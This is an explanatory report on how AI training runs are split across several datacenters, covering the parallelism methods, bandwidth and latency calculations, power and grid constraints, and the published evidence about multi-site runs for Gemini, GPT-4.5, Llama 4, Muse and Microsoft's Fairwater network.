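# Training one AI model across several datacenters: engineering, reporting thresholds and jurisdiction

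## What does it mean to train one model in several places, and why is it done?

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training run is the whole computation that produces the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data, mostly text. The chips have to exchange more data in this phase than in any other.

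Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A run's size is its total FLOP, and a cluster's speed is its FLOP per second. Readers of news reports and laws often have to work out which one a number refers to. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, put the size of the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta spread that over 16,000 chips and 72 days, an average speed of roughly 6 × 10^18 FLOP per second. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier runs nearer 10^26 FLOP.

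No single chip can hold a model of that size, so every large run divides its work among thousands of chips. Training in several places means that some of the chips are in another building, on another campus (a group of datacenter buildings on one site) or in another region (a wider area that may hold several campuses). The arithmetic stays the same, but the links between the chips are longer and usually carry less data per second.

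### One training step

A training run proceeds in steps, each using one batch of data. In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process a share of the batch. Each group measures how far its copy's predictions fall from the real text and computes a gradient, which contains one small correction for every weight and is therefore about as large as the model itself. The groups then combine their gradients and apply the same combined correction to every copy, so all copies begin the next step with identical weights.

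Dividing the batch this way costs nothing in quality, because the gradient of a batch is just the average of the gradients of its parts. Suppose one site processes 60% of the batch and another 40%. The combined gradient is

g = 0.6 g₁ + 0.4 g₂

which is, up to rounding, what one site would have computed from the whole batch. It also follows that a bigger site can take a bigger share, so that both finish at about the same moment. The operation that forms this sum and gives every copy the result is the all-reduce. Two sites can simply swap gradients; a larger number can form a ring and pass partial sums around it, so that each link carries about one gradient's worth of data in each direction.

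Training is synchronous when all chips finish a step and combine their results before the next step begins. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026), a proposal for new network hardware between datacenters, argues that a run over many sites should stay as close to synchronous as possible. Synchronous training makes chips wait for communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives an example in which a step takes four seconds to compute and one more to synchronise, so communication takes up 20% of the run. Engineers can avoid part of this delay by sending the gradient of the model's last layer while the chips are still working on the earlier ones. Low-communication training goes further and lets each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. The copies of the model drift apart in the meantime, so the mathematics above no longer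 holds exactly.

The copy of the model at each site is too large for one chip, so the site divides it among its chips. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different groups of chips, which pass intermediate results along. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. Expert parallelism applies to models built from many specialised sub-networks and places those sub-networks on different chips. *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining over the internet, notes that these methods are normally designed for connections between chips with delays of a few microseconds and speeds of hundreds of gigabits per second.

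Researchers disagree about how to divide training between distant sites. *CrossPipe* (2025) finds that pipeline parallelism is the most feasible option between datacenters, while *PowerScale* (2026) favors data parallelism where power is scarce, arguing that splitting the model itself requires constant heavy traffic between sites.

### Bandwidth, latency and oversubscription

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is how long a signal takes to cross it. A signal in ordinary optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and so about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. Spending more on the cable does not shorten this delay.

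The bandwidth between sites can affect training speed far more than the distance between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a run like Llama's completes a step about every 6.2 seconds, and its figures imply a gradient of about 812 gigabytes. If a link of one terabit per second connects two sites 1,000 km apart, sending the gradient takes 6.5 seconds, plus 0.005 seconds for the signal to travel between them. The sites would therefore spend about as long sending as computing. A link with ten times the bandwidth would cut the 6.5 seconds to 0.65, while moving the sites 500 km closer would save only 0.0025 seconds.

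Suppose the two sites had to exchange a thousand small messages within each step, each one waiting for the answer to the last. At 5 milliseconds a crossing, the messages would take at least 5 seconds, and more bandwidth would not remove that delay. Inside a building, at 5 microseconds a message, the same exchanges would take 5 milliseconds. This is why engineers keep tensor parallelism, which needs constant small exchanges, among chips close together and send gradients over the long links.

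Oversubscription is the ratio of the capacity below a network link to the capacity of the link. If the chips in a building can together send 100 terabits per second and the cable out of the building can carry 10, the link is oversubscribed ten to one. This causes no problems while most traffic stays inside the building, but it causes serious delays when every chip needs the link at once, as happens at the end of a synchronous step.

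### Four arrangements that reports run together

The industry calls joining separate buildings or campuses into one training system "scale-across". Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, a report on a talk at the Supercomputing 2026 conference, lists it alongside two older terms, scale-up (chips within one tightly integrated machine) and scale-out (machines within one datacenter). Scale-across can refer to connections between buildings, campuses or regions. Academic usage is similarly broad. *PowerScale* defines geo-distributed training as training across sites that may lie in different cities, states or continents. Neither term specifies how far apart the sites are.

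The mildest case is several buildings on one campus. They are a few kilometres apart at most, the delay is a few microseconds per kilometre, and one operator usually controls the land the cable runs through. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator as a single AI data center, whether or not a network connects them. Its rule of thumb is that the buildings are less than 10 km apart. A run that one source describes as spanning several datacenters may therefore have taken place in a single one by Epoch AI's count.

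Linking campuses some tens of kilometres apart adds a fraction of a millisecond of delay. The changes are mostly practical, since the fibre crosses other people's land and the campuses may have separate grid connections while still depending on the same regional power supply. Regions hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart can draw on entirely different power supplies, but they need long dedicated cables with delays in the milliseconds.

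Whether sites share an owner or a country depends little on the distance between them. Two halls on one campus may belong to different companies, and two campuses 20 km apart may be in different countries. Developers often rent their chips from a compute provider. Epoch AI's table of large sites lists Anthropic as a user of datacenters owned by Amazon and by SpaceXAI, though this doesn't show that any single training run has used both. In the most dispersed runs, volunteers and small firms pool machines over the ordinary internet. INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, was trained this way across three continents. Epoch AI finds that this kind of training is growing about twentyfold a year but is unlikely to reach a frontier amount of computing this decade.

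Some legal rules use a model-based threshold, which counts the total FLOP that went into a model, wherever the developer used them. Others use a facility-based threshold, which counts the computing capacity of one cluster or site. Splitting a training run across sites doesn't change the model's total FLOP, but it can reduce the capacity counted at each site. In 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported a concern that splitting runs could also make it harder for governments to see who has enough computing power to train a frontier model.

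### Why developers split a run

Developers usually train one model in several places to get enough electricity. The fullest account of this is Epoch AI's October 2025 report *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which is built around a calculation for a 10-gigawatt run. Utilities build for peak demand, so many gas plants stand idle most of the year. The largest spare capacity Epoch AI found at one US plant was about 800 megawatts, so a developer who wants several gigawatts from the existing power system has to draw on several plants.

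It has since become less clear how strict the limit on a single site is. The 2025 report put xAI's Colossus at 350 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site at 240. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic drew about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, and Abilene drew 824. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the power needed to train a frontier model has been doubling roughly every year, according to Ostrovsky. On those trends, the power available at the largest site is keeping up with the needs of the largest training run.

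The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a developer can rarely use all of a record-size site for one run; three companies use Colossus 2, for example. Second, the trends will soon reach physical limits. Ostrovsky points out that the largest US power plant generates around 7 gigawatts, while a training run could need 10 by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's 2025 report puts even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors at 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI expected a single campus to supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and a network of sites to supply 2 to 45. Those ranges overlap, so a developer planning a run at the low end could use either one campus or several sites.

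The wait for a grid connection is another reason to split a training run, though a weaker one than it looks. According to Epoch AI's report, US requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the delay in Northern Virginia at up to seven years. TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* summarised a survey that found an average wait of 6.1 years for European sites of 100 megawatts or more. The survey came from AVK, a power equipment supplier that benefits from long waits. All 23 sites in Epoch AI's example are larger than 300 megawatts, so they would still be in the size range that faces these long waits. Splitting a run helps if the pieces go where there is already spare power, but smaller pieces alone do not shorten the queue much.

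The queue may also get shorter. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission in the US, ordered six regional grid operators to defend or change their rules for large customers. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reported their proposals in November. PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed studying new power plants and new large loads together in one twelve-month cycle. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) adds that PJM would connect some customers sooner if they can cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. A training run split across sites suits this arrangement rather well, since the software can give a site that has cut its power use a smaller share of the next batch. These were still proposals in December 2026.

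Utilities are also wary of committing to one enormous customer. If AI demand falls, or a young company defaults, the utility has no customer for the lines and substations it built. Epoch AI reasoned that utilities would therefore prefer several smaller contracts in different regions, where other buyers could take over the power. Utilities have since begun asking developers for collateral. Exelon, which runs utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began requiring binding credit commitments, and its high-probability datacenter load fell from 18 gigawatts to about 11, as TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports. Developers had requested 1,066 gigawatts of US connections, of which the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28%. Much of the rest consists of the same project filed in several places. Collateral reduces the risk of relying on one big customer,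 which weakens Epoch AI's argument, and a developer with several sites has to post it for each one.

The largest change since the 2025 report is the growth of on-site gas power. Epoch AI then called off-grid generation a stopgap and knew of no planned AI datacenter with more than a gigawatt of it. By September 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) had counted 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for on-site power. Its publisher, SemiAnalysis, sells this research and identified the trend early, so it has an interest in the claim, but the direction is hard to doubt. The grid still serves most US datacenter load, as *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. A developer who can generate enough power at one campus has less need to spread training across sites with spare grid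 capacity. Gas projects also face obstacles. The Week's *Data centers* describes a shortage of turbines and a New Mexico project for which state regulators blocked the pipeline.

Two other reasons have little to do with the size of any one connection. A developer can keep expanding by linking another site after the first campus has used up its land and permits. And a smaller developer who rents chips may not find a large block free in one cloud region, which *CrossPipe* gives as a practical reason to train across regions.

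### The case for one campus

Epoch AI argues that splitting training across sites is feasible, but still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get it. Long links add points of failure, and in synchronous training a failure at one site stalls all of them. Splitting also complicates the software that schedules the work and the software that saves the weights at intervals so that a run can restart after a fault. Each site needs its own permits and electricians and has its own local politics. The fibre is cheap compared with the buildings, but running it between states also requires permits.

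The report forecasts that companies will build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and use networks of sites for anything over 10 gigawatts. It gives no forecast for sizes in between, and New Carlisle has already passed one gigawatt. Some builders plan to expand single sites through that range. The datacenter company Crusoe claims that its 1.8-gigawatt Wyoming project can grow to 10 gigawatts.

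I expect the argument for a single campus that matters most to a research team is that it leaves them freer to change methods. Any training method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but some methods that work on one campus don't work across distant sites. Training is currently shifting towards work that is easy to spread out, such as having many copies of a model generate practice data or attempt tasks independently, which requires far less traffic than pretraining. But if someone finds a better method that needs constant exchange between all the chips, a developer with one campus can adopt it at once, while a developer with six sites has to wait for better links or do without it.

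## Which frontier models were trained across several datacenters?

Google and Meta have each published a technical paper about a frontier model they trained on chips in more than one datacenter. OpenAI has said it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, but the clusters may have been in the same building. None of the three companies gave the sites' addresses or the exact distance between them in these accounts. Microsoft has linked datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, and presents them as a single machine for training AI, but in its announcements it has not named any model trained across both.

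How far to trust a claim depends on who made it. Engineers who write a technical paper about their own training run have to explain how the chips shared the work, and other engineers can check the explanation. Company announcements of new sites mostly describe the equipment's intended use. Journalists often pass on what a company told them, sometimes with details that are hard to find elsewhere. Analysts work from unnamed insiders and estimates of each site's size and power, and they can be right without being able to prove it.

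It also matters which part of training the company split. A training run includes the phases after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer could pretrain in one datacenter, copy the weights to another and finish training there. That run would have used two sites without needing an especially fast link between them. Splitting pretraining itself is much harder, because in a synchronous run the sites have to exchange gradients at every step.

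### Google's Gemini models

The earliest of these models is Gemini 1.0, which Google announced in December 2023. The Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Ultra, the largest version, in "multiple datacenters". The training ran on TPUv4 chips, which Google designs itself and installs in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods. Within a SuperPod, the team used model parallelism, which divides one copy of the model among many chips. Across SuperPods it used data parallelism, so the datacenters mainly had to exchange gradients. The training was synchronous, and *Gemini* reports that Google's network had enough bandwidth and low enough latency to support it.

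The team also reported that it kept spare copies of the model's state in memory, so that it could resume an interrupted run from an intact copy rather than from weights saved to storage. On its largest job, the share of time spent on useful new steps rose from 85% to 97%. That figure doesn't show how much the links between datacenters slowed the training, because a step lengthened by a slow link would still count as useful time.

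Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, described the run slightly differently in an interview for DCD's *Training Gemini*, saying that Google had used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He would not say how many. PaLM-2, an earlier Google model, had needed only one facility. Kurian said Google made the change because space and power limit how many machines fit at one site, and because a run on several sites is better protected if one of them has power trouble.

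Kurian's second reason and the usual objection that extra sites add points of failure can both be true. A power cut at one site still stalls the others for a while, but if one of them holds a complete copy of the model, engineers can resume training from that copy instead of an earlier checkpoint.

The two descriptions of Ultra also don't establish how far apart the sites were. "Multiple datacenters" could mean neighbouring buildings, which Epoch AI would count as a single data center. Kurian's wording suggests more separation, because he described several clusters inside each site and expected one site to keep its power when another lost it. His account would fit two campuses a short drive apart as well as two in different states.

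Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a report for SemiAnalysis, described the places where Google was concentrating its AI chips. Three sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, were about 15 miles (24 km) from each other, and a fourth, in Lincoln, was about 50 miles (80 km) away. At 5 microseconds per kilometre, a signal would take around 0.4 milliseconds to travel between the furthest of these sites. Google was also developing three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, and the one in New Albany already held TPUv4 chips. Google could plausibly have trained Gemini Ultra in either region, but Patel and colleagues did not connect the run to any of these campuses.

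Google used the same arrangement with its next generation of chips. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training over several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips, again "distributed across multiple datacenters". The paper does not give the total number of chips, but two full pods would contain 17,920. The 2023 paper spent a paragraph explaining why the network could support a split run, while the 2025 paper mentions the split in one sentence, which suggests that Google had come to regard it as normal.

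The description covers the whole Gemini 2.5 family, and the team didn't say which model the pretraining details that follow belong to. The details are most likely about the largest model, 2.5 Pro, because Google trains models of Flash size and below partly by distillation, in which a small model learns from the predictions of a larger one.

Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Without the new software, each failure could have left healthy machines waiting ten minutes or more. Instead, the software dropped the affected group of chips, lost some tens of seconds, and continued at about 97% of normal speed while the group recovered. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats, which the team ran while debugging the model. New work therefore took up roughly 89% of the run (0.934 × 0.955). The figure for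 Gemini 1.0 was 97%, but the two teams may have counted repeated steps differently. Neither figure isolates the slowdown from using several datacenters.

Patel and colleagues predicted in 2024 that Google would be able to train on a gigawatt of power across several campuses during 2025. *Gemini 2.5* confirms that Google was training across datacenters by then, but it gives no power figure, place names or distances, so it can't confirm the rest of the prediction.

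### GPT-4.5

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on more than one cluster. In a video about the model's pretraining, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company needed more computing power than it had used for GPT-4. That power "was not available as part of one cluster", so "we had to go to multicluster training". Glenn's Digital Garden's *GPT 4.5*, a page in an online notebook about large computer systems, transcribes parts of the video. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits Microsoft's Azure AI "supercomputers", which could describe almost any arrangement.

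Tootoonchian was in a position to know, and he was talking about pretraining. But he didn't mention sites or distances in the transcribed remarks. A cluster is a set of machines on one high-speed network, and two clusters can be in the same building. He also didn't say whether the clusters exchanged gradients at every step, although Patel and colleagues had written the previous September that all frontier models up to then used synchronous training.

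Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the same video, also records that multicluster training was necessary, but it isn't separate evidence because both pages depend on one recording. The notes include an exchange about whether anyone will ever run synchronous pretraining on ten million GPUs, the chips most AI developers use. One speaker expected a run of that size to be "semi-synchronous".

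One hint about how far apart GPT-4.5's training clusters were comes from a paper on stabilising the power use of AI datacenters, which another page of Glenn's Digital Garden quotes and attributes to OpenAI. The quoted passage describes large synchronous jobs whose machines fill most of a datacenter, "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". If OpenAI worked this way when it trained GPT-4.5, the clusters may have been in separate datacenters. But the passage doesn't name a model, and one power grid can cover many US states, so sharing a grid would only loosely limit the distance between them.

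### Llama 4

Meta's *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed published account of a training run that spanned several buildings. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building. It pretrained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, and has since run other jobs of that size across buildings. Like Google, Meta used data parallelism between buildings and the other methods inside them.

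Li and colleagues didn't publish the distance between the Llama 4 buildings, but their measurements allow a rough estimate. 99% of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, and 99% of messages inside a building arrived within 40. Light in fibre covers about 17 km in 85 microseconds, which is roughly the maximum distance. Some of the delay comes from switches, which messages inside a building also pass through. Subtracting the two figures leaves 45 microseconds, or about 9 km. Percentiles don't subtract exactly, so this estimate could be off by several kilometres, but it is consistent with their remark that the links were at the lower end of a range that starts at around 10 km.

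A separate report in Converge Digest described how Meta emptied five adjacent working datacenters, dug trenches for new fibre and quadrupled the network capacity to fit 129,000 H100 GPUs in one cluster. Converge Digest did not name a model, but the cluster's size and the closeness of the buildings match the Llama 4 system, so the two are probably the same.

If the inference is right, whether Llama 4 was trained across several datacenters depends on how a datacenter is defined. Meta counted five, but Epoch AI would probably count one because the buildings are so close together. The engineering problem was real either way, but a run like this gets nearly all of its power from the same local supply, and one local authority could inspect all of it.

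Li and colleagues also studied longer distances, using a test system with spools of fibre up to 500 km long and simulations of much larger systems. They did this to prepare for future runs, which they expect to link regions that may be more than 200 km apart. The production runs they describe used the shorter links.

### Prometheus and the Muse models

Meta is building a much larger system, Prometheus, in and around New Albany, Ohio. Meta's engineering post *Building Prometheus* (February 2026) describes a one-gigawatt cluster, unfinished at the time, that would span several buildings in "a single larger region". A network layer called backend aggregation connects the buildings' separate networks. The post doesn't name any model that Meta trained on the cluster.

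SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* reported in 2025 that Meta was using both its own campuses and leased ones in Ohio, and that SemiAnalysis believed Meta was probably connecting them all through one network. Meta's post later confirmed the general design, but not the list of sites.

Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* quotes Meta as saying it trained both at its "gigawatt-scale Prometheus data center". Meta published more about the system the following week. According to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026), the first phase was complete and Meta had already used it to develop models in the Muse family. Prometheus then held hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta was aiming for about a million. The German hardware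 site Hardwareluxx reports in *Meta Prometheus* that the network joins buildings that are in some cases more than 100 km apart.

These reports are not enough to conclude that Meta trained Muse Wonder across 100 km. Meta has said it used Prometheus and has described the system's longest links, but the reports don't include the number of buildings used in the Muse run. Hardwareluxx also describes equipment for the finished system, while the training used the first phase. It is also unclear which part of the training took place on Prometheus, because Meta's statement about the system covers the training as a whole and Meta credited advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the models.

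A large training run on Prometheus would probably use several buildings. Glenn's Digital Garden's *Meta's GB200 cluster* (2026) describes an 83,000-GPU Meta cluster spread over five 30-megawatt buildings, or about 16,600 GPUs per building. Part of Prometheus uses the same type of rack. If Prometheus's buildings are similar in size, a run with as many GPUs as Llama 4 would need at least seven. They could still be neighbours, as the buildings apparently were for Llama 4. Other Prometheus buildings may also be much bigger, which would reduce the number needed.

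In Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, Dan Rabinovitsj of Meta described plans to scale AI across regions hundreds of kilometres apart. The article also reported that Prometheus was already running, with some of its machines in tents so that Meta could install them faster.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its new Fairwater datacenter in Atlanta, which began operating in October, to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes each site as one cluster of interconnected GPUs and the link between them as a dedicated optical network. The company had added 120,000 miles of fibre across the US in a year for this network, which is designed for a much longer distance than any of the runs above is known to have covered.

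Microsoft has come close to saying that a training run already uses both sites. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft general manager Alistair Speirs says that a single site no longer trains a model alone, and that "it's a network of sites supporting that one job". The same article says that GPUs must share their results and update the model together, and Microsoft promises in it that distant sites can cooperate on "nearly real-time model training". Microsoft evidently wants customers to think of synchronous training across states.

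Other passages are more cautious. *Infinite scale* says that training has become a collection of separate workloads, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and describes the network as a way to move those workloads between sites. On this reading, a developer could pretrain a model in Wisconsin while machines in Atlanta generated synthetic data for it. Speirs could fairly call that one job, although the two sites would not need to exchange gradients.

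Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, said that developers need to be able to train across regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because they had not reached Microsoft's scale. His remark suggests that Microsoft had not completed a cross-region run either, since he would probably have mentioned one, though he may have meant only that Microsoft's competitors had not needed it yet.

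OpenAI has since confirmed that it uses Fairwater machines. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), published in May, describes a network protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths. OpenAI had installed it on all of its largest supercomputers with Nvidia's GB200 chips, which it uses to train frontier models, including a site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater systems. It had also used the protocol to train several of its models. The post is about traffic inside a cluster and does not mention a single training run that spanned Abilene and Fairwater, or both Fairwater sites.

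None of these documents shows that a pretraining run has spanned Wisconsin and Atlanta. The announcements are about a year old, and Microsoft or OpenAI may have done such a run since. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that the two companies planned to connect very large campuses and train across the country. The plan and the finished network make such a run more likely, but to confirm one, a developer would still have to name the model and say what data crossed the link.

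Microsoft's network looks fast enough on paper to train one model across its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, but no such run has been published. Scott Guthrie, the Microsoft executive who wrote *Infinite scale*, told a 2025 conference that the company's AI network supported up to 400 terabits of bandwidth, according to Glenn's Digital Garden. If the Wisconsin–Atlanta link carried a tenth of that, or 40 terabits per second, one site could send the other a gradient the size of Llama 3.1 405B's in about 0.16 seconds, and the distance would add around 0.006 seconds. A step of Llama 3.1 405B's training run took about 6 seconds. This estimate assumes that no other traffic used the link and that nothing went wrong on it.

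### Grading the evidence

The table lists the strongest source for each case and what that source supports. "Paper" means a technical paper by the developer, and "announcement" covers other public statements by the company or its staff.

| Model or system | What the evidence supports | Distance between sites | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | One synchronous run across several datacenters | Not published | Paper: *Gemini*; interview with DCD |
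| Gemini 2.5 | Synchronous pretraining across several datacenters | Not published | Paper: *Gemini 2.5* |
| GPT-4.5 | Pretraining across several clusters, possibly in one building | Not published | Announcement: staff video that Glenn's Digital Garden transcribes |
| Llama 4 | Pretraining across several buildings on 100,000+ GPUs | Probably about 10 km, estimated from delays | Paper: Li and colleagues |
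| Muse Wonder | Training at Prometheus, number of buildings unknown | Some linked buildings over 100 km apart | Announcement, quoted by Hindustan Times; the distance is press reporting by Hardwareluxx |
| Fairwater | A network for joint training, with no named model | About 1,100 km | Announcements: Microsoft; OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Plans to train on several campuses in 2024 | Not published | Analysts' claim: Patel and colleagues |

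The evidence gets weaker as the distances get longer. Llama 4 is the best-documented run for which the distance can be estimated, and its buildings were probably close together. The two Gemini runs may have covered more ground, but Google has not disclosed the sites. For links of more than 100 km, the sources describe equipment but don't name a model trained with it. This matters for regulation because a run across several states might look like several smaller projects, while a run across neighbouring buildings is visibly a single project.

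Anthropic is the hardest company in the table to classify. Patel and colleagues wrote that it was already carrying out plans to extend large training runs from one site to several campuses, but they named no site or model. Anthropic does have access to several sites, since it uses Amazon's and SpaceXAI's datacenters, and DCD reported that it was using both Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips in 2023. But a developer with several suppliers might train a different model with each, or pretrain a model with one and run it with another.

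These documents don't show whether xAI, Amazon or the large Chinese developers have trained a frontier model across sites, but any of these companies may have done so without saying so publicly. Google refused to tell DCD how many locations it had used, even after its own paper had disclosed that there were several. Patel and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI companies had effectively stopped publishing their methods for keeping large runs going through hardware failures, because the methods had become too valuable to share. A developer that had worked out how to train across distant campuses would have the same reason not to disclose it.

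## How is one synchronous run divided between campuses?

Engineers divide a synchronous run between sites by keeping the chips that exchange the most data closest together. Chips that share work by tensor or expert parallelism stay in one part of a building, pipeline parallelism can span a whole building, and data parallelism can run between buildings. Meta arranged its Llama 4 run this way. Other researchers would put the pipeline between the sites and keep data parallelism inside them. Much of the disagreement is about how many bytes each arrangement sends.

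### What two buildings have to send each other

Suppose two buildings, A and B, jointly train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 406 billion weights and a gradient of 812 gigabytes. *CrossPipe* models this training run with a batch of 2,048 passages of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 16.8 million tokens per step. Between one layer and the next, the model represents each token as 16,384 numbers, called activations, which take up about 550 gigabytes for the whole batch. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model has 100 equal layers and that the link between the buildings carries 2 terabits per second in each direction.

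With tensor parallelism between the buildings, each would hold half of every layer, and they would have to exchange activations inside each layer. The usual design needs two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. That makes 400 exchanges of 550 gigabytes, or 220 terabytes in each direction. The link would need almost 15 minutes to carry this, for a step that takes about six seconds to compute. Expert parallelism has a similar problem, because at every layer the chips must send each token to wherever the right sub-networks are. *CrossPipe* rules out both methods between datacenters for this reason. Even inside one building, engineers often keep tensor parallelism within a single server. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes a system of more than 9,600 GPUs in which only data-parallel and pipeline traffic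 travels between servers.

A pipeline between the buildings sends far less data. If A holds layers 1 to 50 and B holds layers 51 to 100, A sends B one set of activations, 550 gigabytes. B then sends back the gradients of those activations, another 550 gigabytes, which A uses to work out the corrections to its own weights.

With data parallelism, the buildings exchange gradients, which takes 812 gigabytes in each direction however many tokens the batch contains.

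A comparison for any model follows from this. Let T be the number of tokens in a batch, d the number of activations per token, and N the number of weights. In each direction,

pipeline: T × d numbers per step

data parallelism: N numbers per step

The two are equal when T = N / d. For Llama 3 405B, *CrossPipe* puts N / d at 24.8 million tokens, so smaller batches favor the pipeline and larger ones favor data parallelism.

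Engineers split the batch into small slices called microbatches and pass them through the pipeline one after another, so that campus B doesn't sit idle while campus A processes the whole batch. Adding more microbatches of the same size increases the pipeline's traffic over the link in proportion and leaves the data-parallel traffic unchanged. Splitting the same batch into smaller microbatches doesn't change the volume of traffic, but it increases the number of messages, and B may have to wait for each one.

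Some pipelines also cross the link several times. Inside one building, engineers often give each group of chips several separate chunks of layers so that the chips spend less time idle at the start and end of a step. In a looping schedule, A might hold layers 1–25 and 51–75 while B holds 26–50 and 76–100. Each microbatch then goes from A to B, back to A and to B again, and reverses this route in the backward pass, so it crosses the link three times in each pass. A V-shaped schedule gives A the first and last quarters of the model and B the middle half, and needs two crossings in each pass.

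The table compares the Llama-sized model with one the size of DeepSeek-V3, using the same batch for both. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many specialised sub-networks (experts) and passes each token through only a few of them. It has 685 billion weights but only 7,168 activations per token.

| Arrangement between the two buildings | Llama-sized dense model | DeepSeek-sized mixture of experts |
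|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 812 GB each way | 1,370 GB each way |
| Pipeline, one crossing each way | 550 GB | 240 GB |
| Pipeline, V-shaped schedule | 1,100 GB | 480 GB |
| Pipeline, looping schedule | 1,650 GB | 720 GB |

For the dense model, whether pipelining or data parallelism sends less data depends on the schedule. For the mixture of experts, even the looping pipeline sends about half as much as data parallelism. Each token uses only a few experts, but the tokens in a batch together use nearly all of them, so the gradient that data parallelism sends has to cover every expert's weights.

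### Summing gradients in two stages

A building usually holds several copies of the model. In a hierarchical all-reduce, the copies in each building first add up their gradients. The buildings then exchange these sums once, and each distributes the total to its own copies, so the copies don't all need to send their gradients to the other building.

Suppose A and B hold two copies each. For one weight, the copies in A compute corrections of 0.2 and 0.4, and the copies in B compute 0.1 and 0.3. A's sum is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. The buildings swap these sums, and each adds them to get 1.0. Every copy then divides the total by four and applies a correction of 0.25, the same as if all four copies were in one room.

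Only one gradient, 812 gigabytes, crosses in each direction. If each copy sent its gradient to both copies in the other building, four gradients would cross. A single ring through all four copies would send about one and a half, because the ring has to pass between the buildings twice. As the number of copies grows, the ring's traffic approaches two gradients, so the hierarchy can cut traffic by up to about half compared with the ring. *The Life of a Token* (2026), an overview of how AI data moves through networks, describes training software that applies the same hierarchy on a smaller scale, with separate operations inside a server and between servers, since links inside a server are faster and less exposed to congestion.

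The saving requires extra memory. Meta's Li and colleagues tested the method on a dense model with 17 billion weights, using two groups of two copies. One copy in each group had to hold a complete gradient during the exchange, which left less memory for training data, so the team halved the microbatch from four passages to two. The hierarchical version was slightly slower than the ordinary one when there was plenty of bandwidth between the groups, but 6.83% faster when the link was oversubscribed sixteen to one. Li and colleagues expect the extra memory use to matter less in very large runs, where the limit on batch size will probably force microbatches down to one passage anyway.

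### Hiding the transfer behind computation

Sending 812 gigabytes over a 2-terabit-per-second link takes about 3.2 seconds. If the transfer began only at the end of a six-second step, the step would take 9.2 seconds. Starting the transfer earlier can avoid almost all of this delay.

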